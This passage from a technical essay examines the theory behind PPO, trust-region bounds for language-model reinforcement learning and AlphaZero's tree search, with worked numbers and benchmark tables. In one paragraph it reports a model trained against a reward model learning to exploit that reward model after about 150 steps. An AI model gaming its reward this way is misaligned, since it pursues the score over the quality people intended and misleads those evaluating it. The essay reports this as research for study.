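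If the features of two states become identical, the network assigns the same action probabilities in both. An update that makes an action less likely in one state then does the same in the other, even if the change exceeds the clip's limit there. On the Atari game Phoenix, Moalla and colleagues saw extremely low probability ratios around the time of the collapse. They describe a vicious circle in which poor features weaken the trust region, and the resulting large policy changes make the features worse.

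The programs also could not recover from the collapse. Around that point, PPO's objective fell towards zero by the end of each round of updates, so further training on it barely improved the policy, and the network had lost much of its ability to learn. A table with a separate entry for each state cannot fail in this way, so theorems about tables do not cover this failure. In bounds stated in terms of average error, it would appear only as growing error, which the bounds would not predict.

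### PPO as gradient ascent with reused data

If PPO does not behave much like TRPO, a different theory may suit it better. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) ignores the connection with TRPO and treats PPO as ordinary gradient ascent that uses each batch of data several times.

PPO's first step in each round follows an estimate of the true policy gradient. The later steps reuse the same data, although the policy has changed. An exact correction would multiply the ratios for all actions up to the current time step, but such products can quickly become very large. A hundred ratios of 1.05 multiply to 131. The correction would also need the current policy's advantages, which the program can't estimate from old data. PPO keeps only the ratio for the current action, clips it, and uses the old advantages. The later steps are therefore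 biased, but they need no new data.

The first result limits this bias. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and θ_old for their values when the program collected the data, then

difference between the true gradient and PPO's direction ≤ R × |θ − θ_old|.

The proof starts from the performance difference lemma, as TRPO's does, and shows that the mismatch in visited states grows at most in proportion to the change in the parameters.

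The constant R is about 8 billion if rewards are at most 1 in size, the gradient of the log-probability of an action is at most 1, γ = 0.99, the clip is 0.2 and episodes last 1,000 steps. Under the same assumptions, neither gradient can exceed 20,000 in any parameter, so the two never differ by more than 40,000, and the bound is vacuous once the parameters have moved by about 0.000005. For comparison, Engstrom and colleagues' standard PPO used policy learning rates between 0.00015 and 0.0004, and its optimiser, Adam, typically moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step.

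With exact gradients, the bias bound leads to a simple convergence theorem. Let C be the number of rounds, K the number of steps per round, η the learning rate, Δ the initial shortfall from the best performance and G the largest possible size of PPO's direction. Then at some point during training, the squared size of the true gradient is at most

2Δ/(ηCK) + η²(K−1)(2K−1)R²G²/6.

The first term shrinks as the program takes more steps. The second comes from the bias and disappears when K = 1, where the method is ordinary gradient ascent. Apart from small corrections, both terms depend on the learning rate η and the number of steps per round K only through their product ηK. Halving η and doubling K therefore leaves the bound almost unchanged.

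Döring and colleagues see the main advantage of reusing data as making up for a low learning rate with extra steps, without collecting more experience. Nobody knows the best learning rate in advance, and a low one is safer. They also give an example in which reuse hurts. With the ideal learning rate, gradient ascent reaches the maximum of −x² in a single step, so any further biased step can only move away from it.

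The theorem for real PPO has more terms because the program works with samples. Each pass divides the data into m small batches, so a round of K passes has Km updates. In slightly simplified form, the expected squared gradient at the best point is at most the sum of the following terms.

| Term | Where it comes from | What makes it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 2Δ/(ηCKm) | Distance still to climb | More or larger updates |
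| c₁(ηKm)² | Change of the policy within a round | Fewer or smaller updates per round |
| c₂ηKm/ε | Clipping, where ε is the width of the range | Fewer or smaller updates per round, or a wider range |
| 12σ²/N | Noise in a batch of N time steps | More data per round |
| 12T²Π²δ² | Bias δ in the advantage estimates, for episodes of T steps | Better advantage estimates |

(Π is the limit on the gradient of the log-probability, σ² measures the noise of one sample, and c₁ and c₂ are constants.)

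Because of the third term, a tighter clip makes the guarantee worse, contrary to the usual view that it is safer. A tighter clip discards more samples and so distorts the gradient. More training does not reduce the last term, which is 12 million times δ² for episodes of 1,000 steps and Π = 1.

The theorem is also weaker than TRPO's. It guarantees only that the gradient was small at some point during training, not that each update improves the policy or that the final policy is good. In the earlier example with two doors, the gradient is zero at the worst possible policy.

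The assumptions are milder than those in Liu and colleagues' convergence proof, which required extremely wide networks, but they still exclude many working programs. The number of states and actions must be finite, which rules out the simulated robots in the experiments above. The advantage estimates must have limited bias, and no theory shows that a value network achieves this. The analysed algorithm also drops every sample whose ratio is outside the range, whereas PPO keeps those that would undo a mistaken change. Döring and colleagues acknowledge that all their constants are huge and offer the result to explain PPO's structure rather than to provide practical settings.

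### Adding the value network to the proof

Döring and colleagues take the advantage estimates as given, but in practice the value network learns at the same time as the policy. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the two together. Errors in the value network distort the policy's updates, and each change in the policy alters the values the network has to learn.

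PPO estimates advantages by combining the observed rewards with the value network's estimates for later states. A setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls the mix, and a higher λ gives the rewards more weight. Su and colleagues show that an error in the estimate for the current state cancels, as expected of a baseline, but errors for later states remain, with a total weight of at most γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ). This is 0.83 for the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. At λ = 1 it is zero, so the value network affects only the noise in the gradient and adds no bias. At the common settings, the 50% errors that Ilyas and colleagues measured could therefore still bias the gradient, unless they are similar across states.

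The proof gives a sufficient condition for keeping the feedback between the policy and value networks under control. The feedback grows with the square of the policy's learning rate divided by the value network's, so the value network should learn faster. The condition is not necessary, so training may still work when it fails.

Like TRPO's bound, this one requires tiny steps. Su and colleagues assume that the average KL divergence from the policy that collected the data stays within a limit κ. Two terms of their bound grow in proportion to κ, one for the change in the states visited and one for clipping. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a clip of 0.2, these terms alone exceed the largest possible squared gradient unless κ is below about 0.00003. That is close to the limit from TRPO's bound for γ = 0.99 and far below the steps that programs take. The difficulty remains without the link to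 TRPO because any such proof must cover the worst case, in which small changes in the actions lead to very different states by the end of a long episode.

The main theorem also assumes a finite number of possible episodes, and its guarantee is informative only if each batch contains more episodes than that number. A second version avoids this requirement but needs a table of values. Su and colleagues tested parts of the theory on tasks of two and eight steps. In the longer task, with 64 updates per batch, a value network that learned slowly disturbed the clipping about five times as much as one that learned quickly. With 16 updates per batch, clipping never took effect. Su and colleagues present these experiments as illustrations and did not test whether the predicted rates hold.

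### A flaw in the advantage estimates

Döring and colleagues' most practical result concerns the same setting, λ. One can estimate an advantage by adding up the rewards over one or more steps and then using the value network to estimate the rest. Longer estimates rely less on the value network but are noisier. The standard method, generalised advantage estimation, averages them all, giving each λ times the weight of the estimate one step shorter.

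The formula assumes that episodes never end. When an episode does end, PPO in effect gives the longest available estimate all the weight meant for longer ones. With λ = 0.95, the ten-step estimate for a state ten steps before the end should have a weight of about 3%, but it gets 63%. Döring and colleagues call this tail-mass collapse. They correct it by scaling up the weights of all available estimates in proportion, which gives the ten-step estimate about 8%.

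The correction makes the estimates less noisy but more dependent on the value network. Döring and colleagues expected it to help most where the last few steps decide the outcome, and tested it on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Over 20 runs with standard settings, the corrected version learned substantially faster and landed sooner. A version that adjusted the weights only for the maximum length of an episode, and not for its actual end, performed about as well as standard PPO, which also fits their explanation. The correction also helped in a small test on a simulated four-legged robot. But the prediction came from examining how PPO estimates advantages, and does not depend on the convergence theorem.

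## Does the trust-region argument hold for language models?

The largest systems trained with PPO-style updates are language models. Compared with a simulated robot, a language model often takes more steps per episode, has far more actions to choose from and starts from a policy that can already do part of the task. These differences all affect the argument for small policy updates.

### Tokens as actions

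A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In the corresponding MDP, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. For a maths problem or a programming task, an automatic check gives one reward at the end, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training normally doesn't discount this reward, so γ is 1.

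PPO's value network would typically be as large as the language model itself. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does without one. In the version that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the advantage of each answer is

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

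If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method, lists this as a limitation, because a single number can't show which steps of a long solution were right. In policy iteration terms, GRPO's evaluation step is Monte Carlo estimation from a few samples.

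### Which systems use clipping or KL limits?

DeepSeek's reports describe an objective for DeepSeek-V3 that combines PPO's clip with a penalty on the KL divergence from a fixed reference model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the company then produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to the V3 base model with rule-based rewards and no supervised examples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps GRPO but corrects a bias in the KL estimate. It also discards answers with negative advantages if the current policy has moved too far, in KL divergence, from the policy that generated them. Discarding them stabilised some training runs.

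Other developers differ over whether to use the KL penalty. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes a system that carries out research tasks and reports using GRPO with both the clip and the penalty. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) drops the penalty and says recent large open systems have converged on doing the same. Mellum2 still limits its updates with a clip that allows more room for increases than for decreases, and it trains only on text from policies at most two updates old.

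Training without that penalty can still keep a trust region. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point throughout training, whereas TRPO's argument is about the distance from the policy that produced the current data. For language models, clipping normally limits that distance.

*APPO* (2026) attributes two influential changes in clipping to Chinese companies. ByteDance's DAPO raises the upper end of the clipping range, usually from 1.2 to 1.28. CISPO, from the MiniMax-M1 project, caps how much weight a large ratio can have but never blocks an update, so it has no trust region in TRPO's sense.

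### Why the classical bound fails

TRPO's penalty contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², which is infinite when γ = 1. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for answers of at most T tokens:

gain ≥ surrogate gain − 2ξT(T−1)ε².

Here ξ is the largest absolute reward, and ε is the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies after any possible text. The theorem requires only a finite length and a bounded reward. The length is squared because, as in the soup example, an error requires two departures from the old policy, and an answer of T tokens has T(T−1)/2 pairs of positions where they can happen.

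In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each. If two tokens are equally likely, a divergence of 0.0001 corresponds to raising the probability of one from 50% to about 50.7%. Yet the penalty is 1,677, while the largest possible reward is 1.

Smaller steps would eventually satisfy the theorem. For rewards between 0 and 1, the surrogate gain is at most Tε, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if

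ε < 1/(2(T−1)).

For 4,096 tokens the limit is about 0.00012, which would allow a token with a 50% probability to rise to 50.012%. In their largest experiments, Qi and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.2 in answers of up to 16,384 tokens, about 6,500 times the limit for that length.

### Tighter bounds for long answers

Li and colleagues improve the bound. The error at each position depends on how much the choice of token changes and on how far the distribution of the preceding text has shifted. In the classical proof, the bound on this shift grows in proportion to the number of tokens so far. But KL divergences add up along a text, so by Pinsker's inequality the shift grows no faster than the square root of that number. This reduces the penalty in the example from 1,677 to 35.

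They reduce the penalty further when most tokens hardly change. If the total variation distance is at most 0.005 at any token and only 0.05 between the two policies' distributions over whole answers, the penalty is 4.1.

Li and colleagues call their guarantees non-vacuous, but 4.1 is still more than the largest possible reward, and the surrogate would have to predict a gain of more than 4.1 to guarantee an improvement. The true gain or loss in this example cannot exceed 0.05, because the policies' distributions over answers differ by no more than that. This simple limit is far tighter than the new bound, although it can't guarantee an improvement either.

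Their method, Trust Region Masking (TRM), computes the KL divergence at every token of an answer and discards the whole answer if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. The theorem assumes that the divergence stays within the threshold after every text the old policy could have written, but the program checks only a sample of these texts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if this assumption is true, the mask never discards anything. They recommend an acceptance rate above 70% as a check on the assumption, though strictly a single rejection disproves it.

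They also prove a guarantee that doesn't need the assumption. It subtracts the share of rejected answers and other terms from the guaranteed gain, so rejecting 30% lowers the guaranteed gain by at least 0.3 when the maximum reward is 1. Their experiments used a threshold of 0.05, 500 times the value in the worked example. For 4,096 tokens, that threshold alone allows an error of about 2,600.

The method also discards long answers more often than short ones. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the method keeps about 66% of answers with 4,096 tokens but only 19% of those with 16,384. Li and colleagues propose variants that average the divergence over the answer to reduce this bias.

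Qi and colleagues have a second bound, which replaces the largest divergence with the expected sum of the divergences along an answer, D̄:

gain ≥ surrogate gain − 4ξD̄.

This bound does not contain the square of the answer's length, and they consider it better suited to long answers. But it can never guarantee an improvement. The expected advantage at a token is at most 2ξ times the total variation distance there, so the surrogate gain is at most 2ξD̄, which is half the penalty. The bound only limits how much worse the policy can get, so it is weaker than TRPO's result.

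Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that an early change affects more of the answer than a late one. Their method, CPPO, has a tighter limit at the beginning than at the end. It also keeps a running average of the changes so far and tightens the limit further when that average gets too high. The penalty becomes

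2ξT(T−1) × (loosest limit at any token) × (limit on the running average).

The theorem assumes that both limits hold throughout every answer, and that the weights used to set the limits don't fall proportionally faster than the number of tokens left. For one model, the limit rises from 0.15 to about 0.19 over an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, and the running average may reach 0.015. The penalty is then about 360,000, compared with 2.9 million for a uniform limit of 0.15. This eightfold improvement makes no practical difference, because both penalties are far larger than the largest reward, which is about 1.

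In practice, CPPO also responds to violations of this theorem's assumptions but does not rule them out. Masking a token removes its contribution to the update but, as Li and colleagues point out, does not reduce the difference between the two policies. Updates for other tokens may still push the policies further apart, just as they can push PPO's ratios out of the clipping range.

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends TRPO's theorem to any measure of distance that is at least some positive constant times the square of the total variation distance. But the theorem retains the factor 1/(1−γ)², so it guarantees nothing for language models trained with γ = 1. Its practical value is in classifying methods by the distance they limit and how they estimate it.

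### Why one token's ratio is a poor measure

PPO computes the ratio ρ only for the token the model sampled, whereas the total variation distance is half the average of |ρ − 1| over all the tokens it could have sampled. A single ratio is therefore a very noisy estimate of that distance. It is also misleading when there are thousands of possible tokens and most are unlikely, as two examples from Qi and colleagues show.

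| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Change in probability | PPO's clip at 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | Blocks any further increase |
| Common | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | Allows a further decrease |

The clip stops the small change and allows the large one to continue. DPPO, from Qi and colleagues, instead blocks further movement once a measure of the change in probability passes a threshold. The simplest version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, which is a lower bound on the total variation distance. In their experiments, it worked about as well as a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens.

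They also examined which tokens the clip affects. Most had probabilities below 0.15, and they included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since" that begin a new step in an argument. Removing the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made the model Qwen3-1.7B-Base learn substantially faster.

Removing only the upper limit for these tokens kept the model's choices varied but did not significantly speed up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but then the choices became too uniform and performance dropped. Removing both limits worked best. These results complicate the usual argument for asymmetric clipping, that rare tokens mainly need more room to become likely.

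Some methods, such as GSPO, apply the clip to whole answers instead of individual tokens. *DCPO* (2025) reports that GSPO's clipping excluded more than 11% of tokens from the updates on one model and more than 15% on another, much more than token-level clipping did. But GSPO still scored higher than GRPO in Cai and colleagues' tests, so discarding fewer tokens isn't always better.

### When the generator and the trainer disagree

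Language-model training has a source of error that hardly arises with small networks. One program, built for speed, generates the answers, and another computes the updates. Even with identical parameters, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they use different number formats and add numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ.

The differences can be large in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks. A rounding error can change which subnetworks it selects. According to Li and colleagues, a token may then have a probability of 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other. If the trainer's probability is the higher one and the answer was bad, PPO doesn't clip the update, so that mistaken increases in probability can be corrected. The token then gets about 900 times its normal weight in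 the update, even though the policy itself hasn't changed.

The distance in TRPO's theorem can be positive before the first training step. Mellum2's developers address this by dropping tokens for which the programs' outputs differ too much.

Qi and colleagues tested various limits on the policy change, using 1,460 maths problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could already solve at least some of the time. A stable method should eventually solve all of them. Even at a learning rate of only 0.000001, methods with no limit, including CISPO, collapsed as the disagreement between the two programs grew. DPPO kept the disagreement low and reached nearly perfect scores.

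They then looked for the smallest intervention that would prevent the collapse. They only needed to block updates that lower the probability of a token in a bad answer once that probability has fallen by 0.5. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. The experiment is good evidence that some limit is necessary, but for answers of 8,000 tokens, a limit of 0.5 is about 8,000 times what the theorem would allow.

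The choice of policy to measure the distance from also mattered. Hilton and colleagues had found that PPO could stay close to a recent policy instead of the one that collected the data. Some language-model programs similarly recompute the old probabilities in the trainer and measure the distance from those. When Qi and colleagues made this one change to DPPO, training collapsed. The recomputed probabilities leave out the disagreement between the trainer and the program that generates the text, so the limit can't control it. TRPO's theorem is a good guide on this point because it uses the distance from the policy that produced the data.

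### Do methods closer to the theory win?

Mao and colleagues compared the methods on four versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of language models. They trained the models on about 17,000 maths problems and tested them on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem. Each score is the percentage of correct answers at the method's best point in training, and all methods had the same number of training steps. "Base" models have had only pretraining. TRM-Avg discards answers with a high average divergence instead of a high maximum.

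| Method | 1.7B, after further training | 1.7B Base | 8B Base | 30B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a raised upper clip | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | Collapsed |
| TRM-Max | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM-Avg | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

Measuring the change in probability instead of the ratio helped. DPPO beat GRPO by 0.3 to 11 points, with the largest gain on the 30B model, which also wrote the longest answers. CPPO added another 2 to 6 points.

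But methods closer to the theorem didn't always score higher. TRM-Max limits the maximum divergence, as TRPO's theorem requires, yet it scored lower than TRM-Avg on all four models. On the 30B model, it scored 18 points lower than GRPO. Li and colleagues had found that both TRM versions stabilised training on an 8B model, where ordinary clipping made instability worse. The 30B model is a mixture of experts with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, so TRM-Max may have rejected too many answers. CISPO, which has no trust region, beat DPPO on the three smaller models.

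CPPO supports the theory better because it tests a specific prediction. If changes early in an answer matter more, the order of the limits should matter, not just their range. Mao and colleagues randomly shuffled the limits among the positions of each answer, and performance fell. The prediction came from analysing how the surrogate's error spreads through an answer, and it held even though the bound from the same analysis is vacuous.

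Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 12 combinations of distance measures and estimates. The resulting models' average scores on four maths tests and four programming tests include the following.

| Method | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 |
| KL-based limit weighted by the token's old probability | 41.5 | 59.7 |

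DPPO's advantage over GRPO was 11.3 points in maths but only 1.4 in programming. The method that did best in maths also did best in programming, by a clear margin. Cai and colleagues attribute that method's success to the shape of the KL divergence and to a more faithful estimate of it.

A simpler possible reason is that the weighted limit was looser. They used the same threshold with and without the weighting, and since a probability is never above 1, weighting by it can only loosen the limit. By the formula they use for DAPO, a token with a probability of 0.1 could rise to about 0.9 before the weighted limit applied, compared with 0.12 under PPO's ordinary clip. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a better measure from that of a looser limit. DAPO's gain of 7 points over GRPO in maths came from raising the upper end of the clip alone.

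A trust region also guards only against a drop in the reward used in training. Qi and colleagues trained a 4B model against a reward model, a network that scores answers to open-ended requests. After 450 steps, DPPO had a reward of 70 and GRPO 45. But DPPO did better on AlpacaEval, an outside test of answer quality, at step 150, when its reward was 51, than at step 450. After step 150, the model was learning to exploit the reward model. At step 150, DPPO won 80.9% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 77.1% for GRPO and 59.4% before training.

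### How much does the pretrained policy contribute?

A rival explanation is that these methods succeed mainly because of pretraining. A language model with random weights would practically never write a correct solution. The rewards in a group of answers would then all be zero, as would the advantages, and GRPO would not improve the model, whatever its limit on step size. If a pretrained model solves a problem 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight answers contain at least one correct answer.

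Pretraining also leaves far fewer likely tokens to choose from at each step. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, the 20 most likely tokens had an average of 99.4% of the probability at the start of training. This may be one reason why updates far beyond the theorem's limit usually do little harm, though nobody has tested it directly.

Scores also varied more with the starting model than with the method. With GRPO, the 1.7B model that had further training before the experiment scored 27.9, and the base model of the same size scored 8.9. That 19-point gap is much larger than the gap between the best and worst methods, which was 6.7 points on the further-trained model and 3.9 on the base model. Even the worst method on the further-trained model scored about twice as high as the best method on the base model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the further training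 also taught the model to reason and the number of updates varied between models.

But a good starting policy isn't enough. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, GRPO raised the maths score from 8.2 to 27.7, while the best method raised it from 8.2 to 41.5. GRPO's gain was 59% of the best method's in maths and 77% in programming. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, the 30B model's results ranged from collapse to a score of 54.8, depending only on the training method. Pretraining can explain why the model produces any correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward, but not why some update rules preserve and extend that ability while others destroy it.

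## In what sense does tree search improve a policy?

AlphaZero searches ahead before each move and then trains its network to predict the search's choices, rather than following a policy gradient. If the search's moves are better than the network's, the network improves by imitating them, and the next search starts from a better network. For this loop to count as policy iteration in Howard's sense, the search would have to produce a policy at least as good as the network's in every position.

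### The AlphaZero loop

The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, known as the prior, and a value v, which estimates the outcome of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). As Silver and colleagues describe it, the program then grows a tree from the current position by running many simulations. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree. In each position it takes the move a with the highest score Q(a) + cP(a)√N/(1 + n(a)). Here P(a) is the prior, n(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took this move, N is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. Q(a) is the average value found after the move, or 0 if no simulation has tried it.
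2. When the program reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it once. If the game is over there, it uses the actual result instead of the network's value.
3. It adds the new value to the average of every move along the path. The sign changes from one level to the next, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The formula in the first step is the PUCT rule. It favours moves that have done well so far, moves to which the network assigns high probability, and moves with few visits.

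After the last simulation, the program plays a move with a probability proportional to its visit count, or simply plays the most visited one. In training it plays both sides to the end of the game. For every position it stores the share of visits y(a) that each move received, along with the final outcome z. Gradient descent then reduces

(z − v)² − Σ y(a) log P(a),

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term trains the value to predict outcomes, which is Monte Carlo evaluation. The second pulls the prior towards the visit shares, and it is smallest when the two are equal.

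The values in this loop are those of a player that searches, whereas Howard's improvement step uses the values of the policy it starts from. *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if the values are exact, shifting the old policy towards moves that are good according to a better player's values still improves the old policy.

AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate training games only after that network had beaten the best previous one by a set margin in a test match. AlphaZero updates a single network continually without this test, so nothing in the loop would stop a bad update. It still won 60 of 100 Go games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

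### One position with three moves

Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C. The network gives them prior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. For simplicity, suppose every visit to A returns a value of 0.1, every visit to B 0.2 and every visit to C 0.5. In a real search, each move's average value would shift as the tree grew. Let c = 1.

All three scores start at 0, and we break the tie in favour of A. The scores are then 0.40 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C, so A gets the next visit too. After that, B leads A by 0.42 to 0.38. The search then switches between A and B until, after 14 simulations, A has eight visits and B has six. By then C's score has risen to 0.37, just above the other two, only because N has grown. The fifteenth simulation visits C and returns a value of 0.5, and the next 26 simulations also visit C.

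| Simulations | A | B | C | Expected value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prior) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.17 |
| 14 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 14% | 9% | 77% | 0.42 |
| 800 | 5% | 3% | 91% | 0.47 |

With 100 simulations the visit shares are a far better policy than the prior. With 14 they are a worse one.

### Expert Iteration and MuZero

DeepMind introduced this loop with AlphaGo Zero. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published much the same idea in 2017 under the name Expert Iteration, and tested it on the board game Hex. They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The network learns to imitate the search, then guides it, which improves the search.

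AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for the rules. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a move and outputs the next hidden state and the reward. A third outputs a prior and a value for any hidden state. The tree search runs entirely on hidden states.

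MuZero is trained so that, over five imagined steps, its predicted rewards, values and move probabilities match the rewards, returns and search results from actual play. Its hidden states are not trained to match real positions. In board games the value target is the final outcome, as in AlphaZero. In Atari games, which can last much longer, it is the discounted reward over the next few steps plus the search's value estimate at the end of them. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also outscored R2D2, the strongest earlier Atari program, in 42 of 57 games.

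### What the theorems about search prove

The best-known theorems concern an older rule called UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. It has no prior, and it chooses the move with the highest

Q(a) + c √(log N / n(a)).

The logarithm in UCT's exploration bonus grows without limit, so UCT never permanently stops trying any move. Coquelin and Munos (2007) note in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* that UCT therefore visits every position in a finite tree infinitely often. UCT finds the best move in the end, and its regret (the total reward it loses by not always following the best branch) eventually grows only logarithmically with the number of simulations.

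UCT can need an enormous number of visits to find the best reward. Coquelin and Munos construct a chain of D decisions in which the program can either stop and collect a reward or continue. The reward for stopping shrinks further down the chain, but the highest reward is at the end. To reach it, UCT must keep trying continuations that look worse than stopping. The number of visits needed at each level is at least exponential in the number needed one level further down, so the total is at least a tower of D−1 exponentials. Leaving out constants, a tower of three is about 3.8 million, and a tower of four has more than 1.6 million digits. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) extends this kind of lower bound to AlphaGo's search.

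The original analysis also had a gap. UCT's bonus comes from an inequality for independent rewards from a fixed distribution, but the rewards below a move in a tree change as the search identifies good replies. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) proved guarantees for a finite number of simulations by replacing the logarithm in the bonus with a power of N. PUCT's bonus, which uses √N, has a similar form.

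Their sample requirement is close to the lowest possible, but it is still large. In the worst case, any method needs on the order of 1/ε^(d+2) samples to learn values to within ε everywhere in a d-dimensional state space. For ten dimensions and an accuracy of 0.1, that is roughly a trillion samples. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) had already objected that worst-case results of this kind do not explain why UCT plays Go well with the few simulations it has time for.

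These theorems fit AlphaZero even less well than they fit UCT. An empty Go board offers 362 choices, including a pass, so 800 simulations amount to about two per choice, and there are some 130,000 sequences of two moves. AlphaZero can use its simulations sensibly only because the prior steers the search away from most of these moves, so theorems that rely on trying every move don't apply to it.

The network's values break another assumption. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) notes that the classical analysis requires an exact model of the game and evaluations that are independent and correct on average. Random playouts to the end of the game provide such evaluations for the policy that plays them. A network returns the same number each time it evaluates the same position, so repeating the evaluation never averages out its error.

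### Visit counts as a penalised greedy step

Another kind of result applies to any number of simulations and takes the network's values as given. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately solve a problem much like the penalised greedy step of policy mirror descent. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a short derivation.

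Let |A| be the number of moves. For convenience, Grill and colleagues count one extra visit for each move, so that its share of visits is y(a) = (1 + n(a))/(|A| + N). The PUCT score can then be written as

Q(a) + λ P(a)/y(a), with λ = c√N/(|A| + N).

Now take the function

F(y) = Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P, y).

F is the expected value of the policy y minus a penalty for moving away from the prior P. Since KL(P, y) is the sum of P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)), the slope of F with respect to y(a) is Q(a) + λP(a)/y(a), which is the PUCT score. Each simulation therefore goes to the move for which increasing y(a) would raise F fastest.

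The shares have to add up to 1, so F is at its maximum when no transfer of visits from one move to another can raise it. All the scores then equal a common number u, and

y(a) = λ P(a)/(u − Q(a)).

Visiting a move lowers its score, so PUCT pushes the scores towards equality. Grill and colleagues prove that, if the values stay constant during the search, each move's visit share ends up within (|A|−1)/(|A|+N) of its share in this solution. For the three-move position and 100 simulations, the solution's shares are 14.1%, 9.3% and 76.6%, and the search visited the moves 14, 9 and 77 times.

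The weight λ falls roughly as c/√N. In the example it is 0.097 after 100 simulations and 0.035 after 800, so a longer search comes closer to a fully greedy choice.

Grill and colleagues prove a similar result for UCT, with a different measure of distance and a uniform prior. The searches in older Go programs were therefore also solving penalised improvement problems, so the result can't explain why AlphaZero is much stronger than those programs.

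### How does search compare with a trust-region step?

TRPO also searches for a policy that is close to the old one and has a higher expected value, but its steps are much smaller. In the three-move position, the KL divergence between the prior and the search's policy is about 1.0 after 100 simulations and 1.9 after 800, while TRPO's usual limit is 0.01. Each gradient step moves AlphaZero's network only part of the way to the search's policy, and the learning rate, not λ, limits how far it moves.

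The penalty in TRPO's theorem also grows with the square of the horizon, to cover the unfamiliar states that a changed policy may reach, whereas the penalty in search does not depend on the horizon and depends mainly on the number of simulations. In *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement*, De Vries, He and colleagues (2025) interpret the number of simulations as a proxy for the accuracy of the values. That is reasonable for errors that average out over many visits, but an error that the network makes throughout a branch does not shrink with more simulations.

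(The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters less. Mirror descent uses KL(y, P), which multiplies the prior by exp(Q/λ). After 100 simulations this would give 8%, 11% and 81%, which is not far from the visit counts. Danihelka and colleagues, whose work appears below, call AlphaZero's version the TRPO regulariser.)

Tree search can make large changes to a policy because it examines the states that the new policy would reach. With a correct model of how salt changes the soup, the cook in the earlier example could have simulated adding the second pinch before adding the first.

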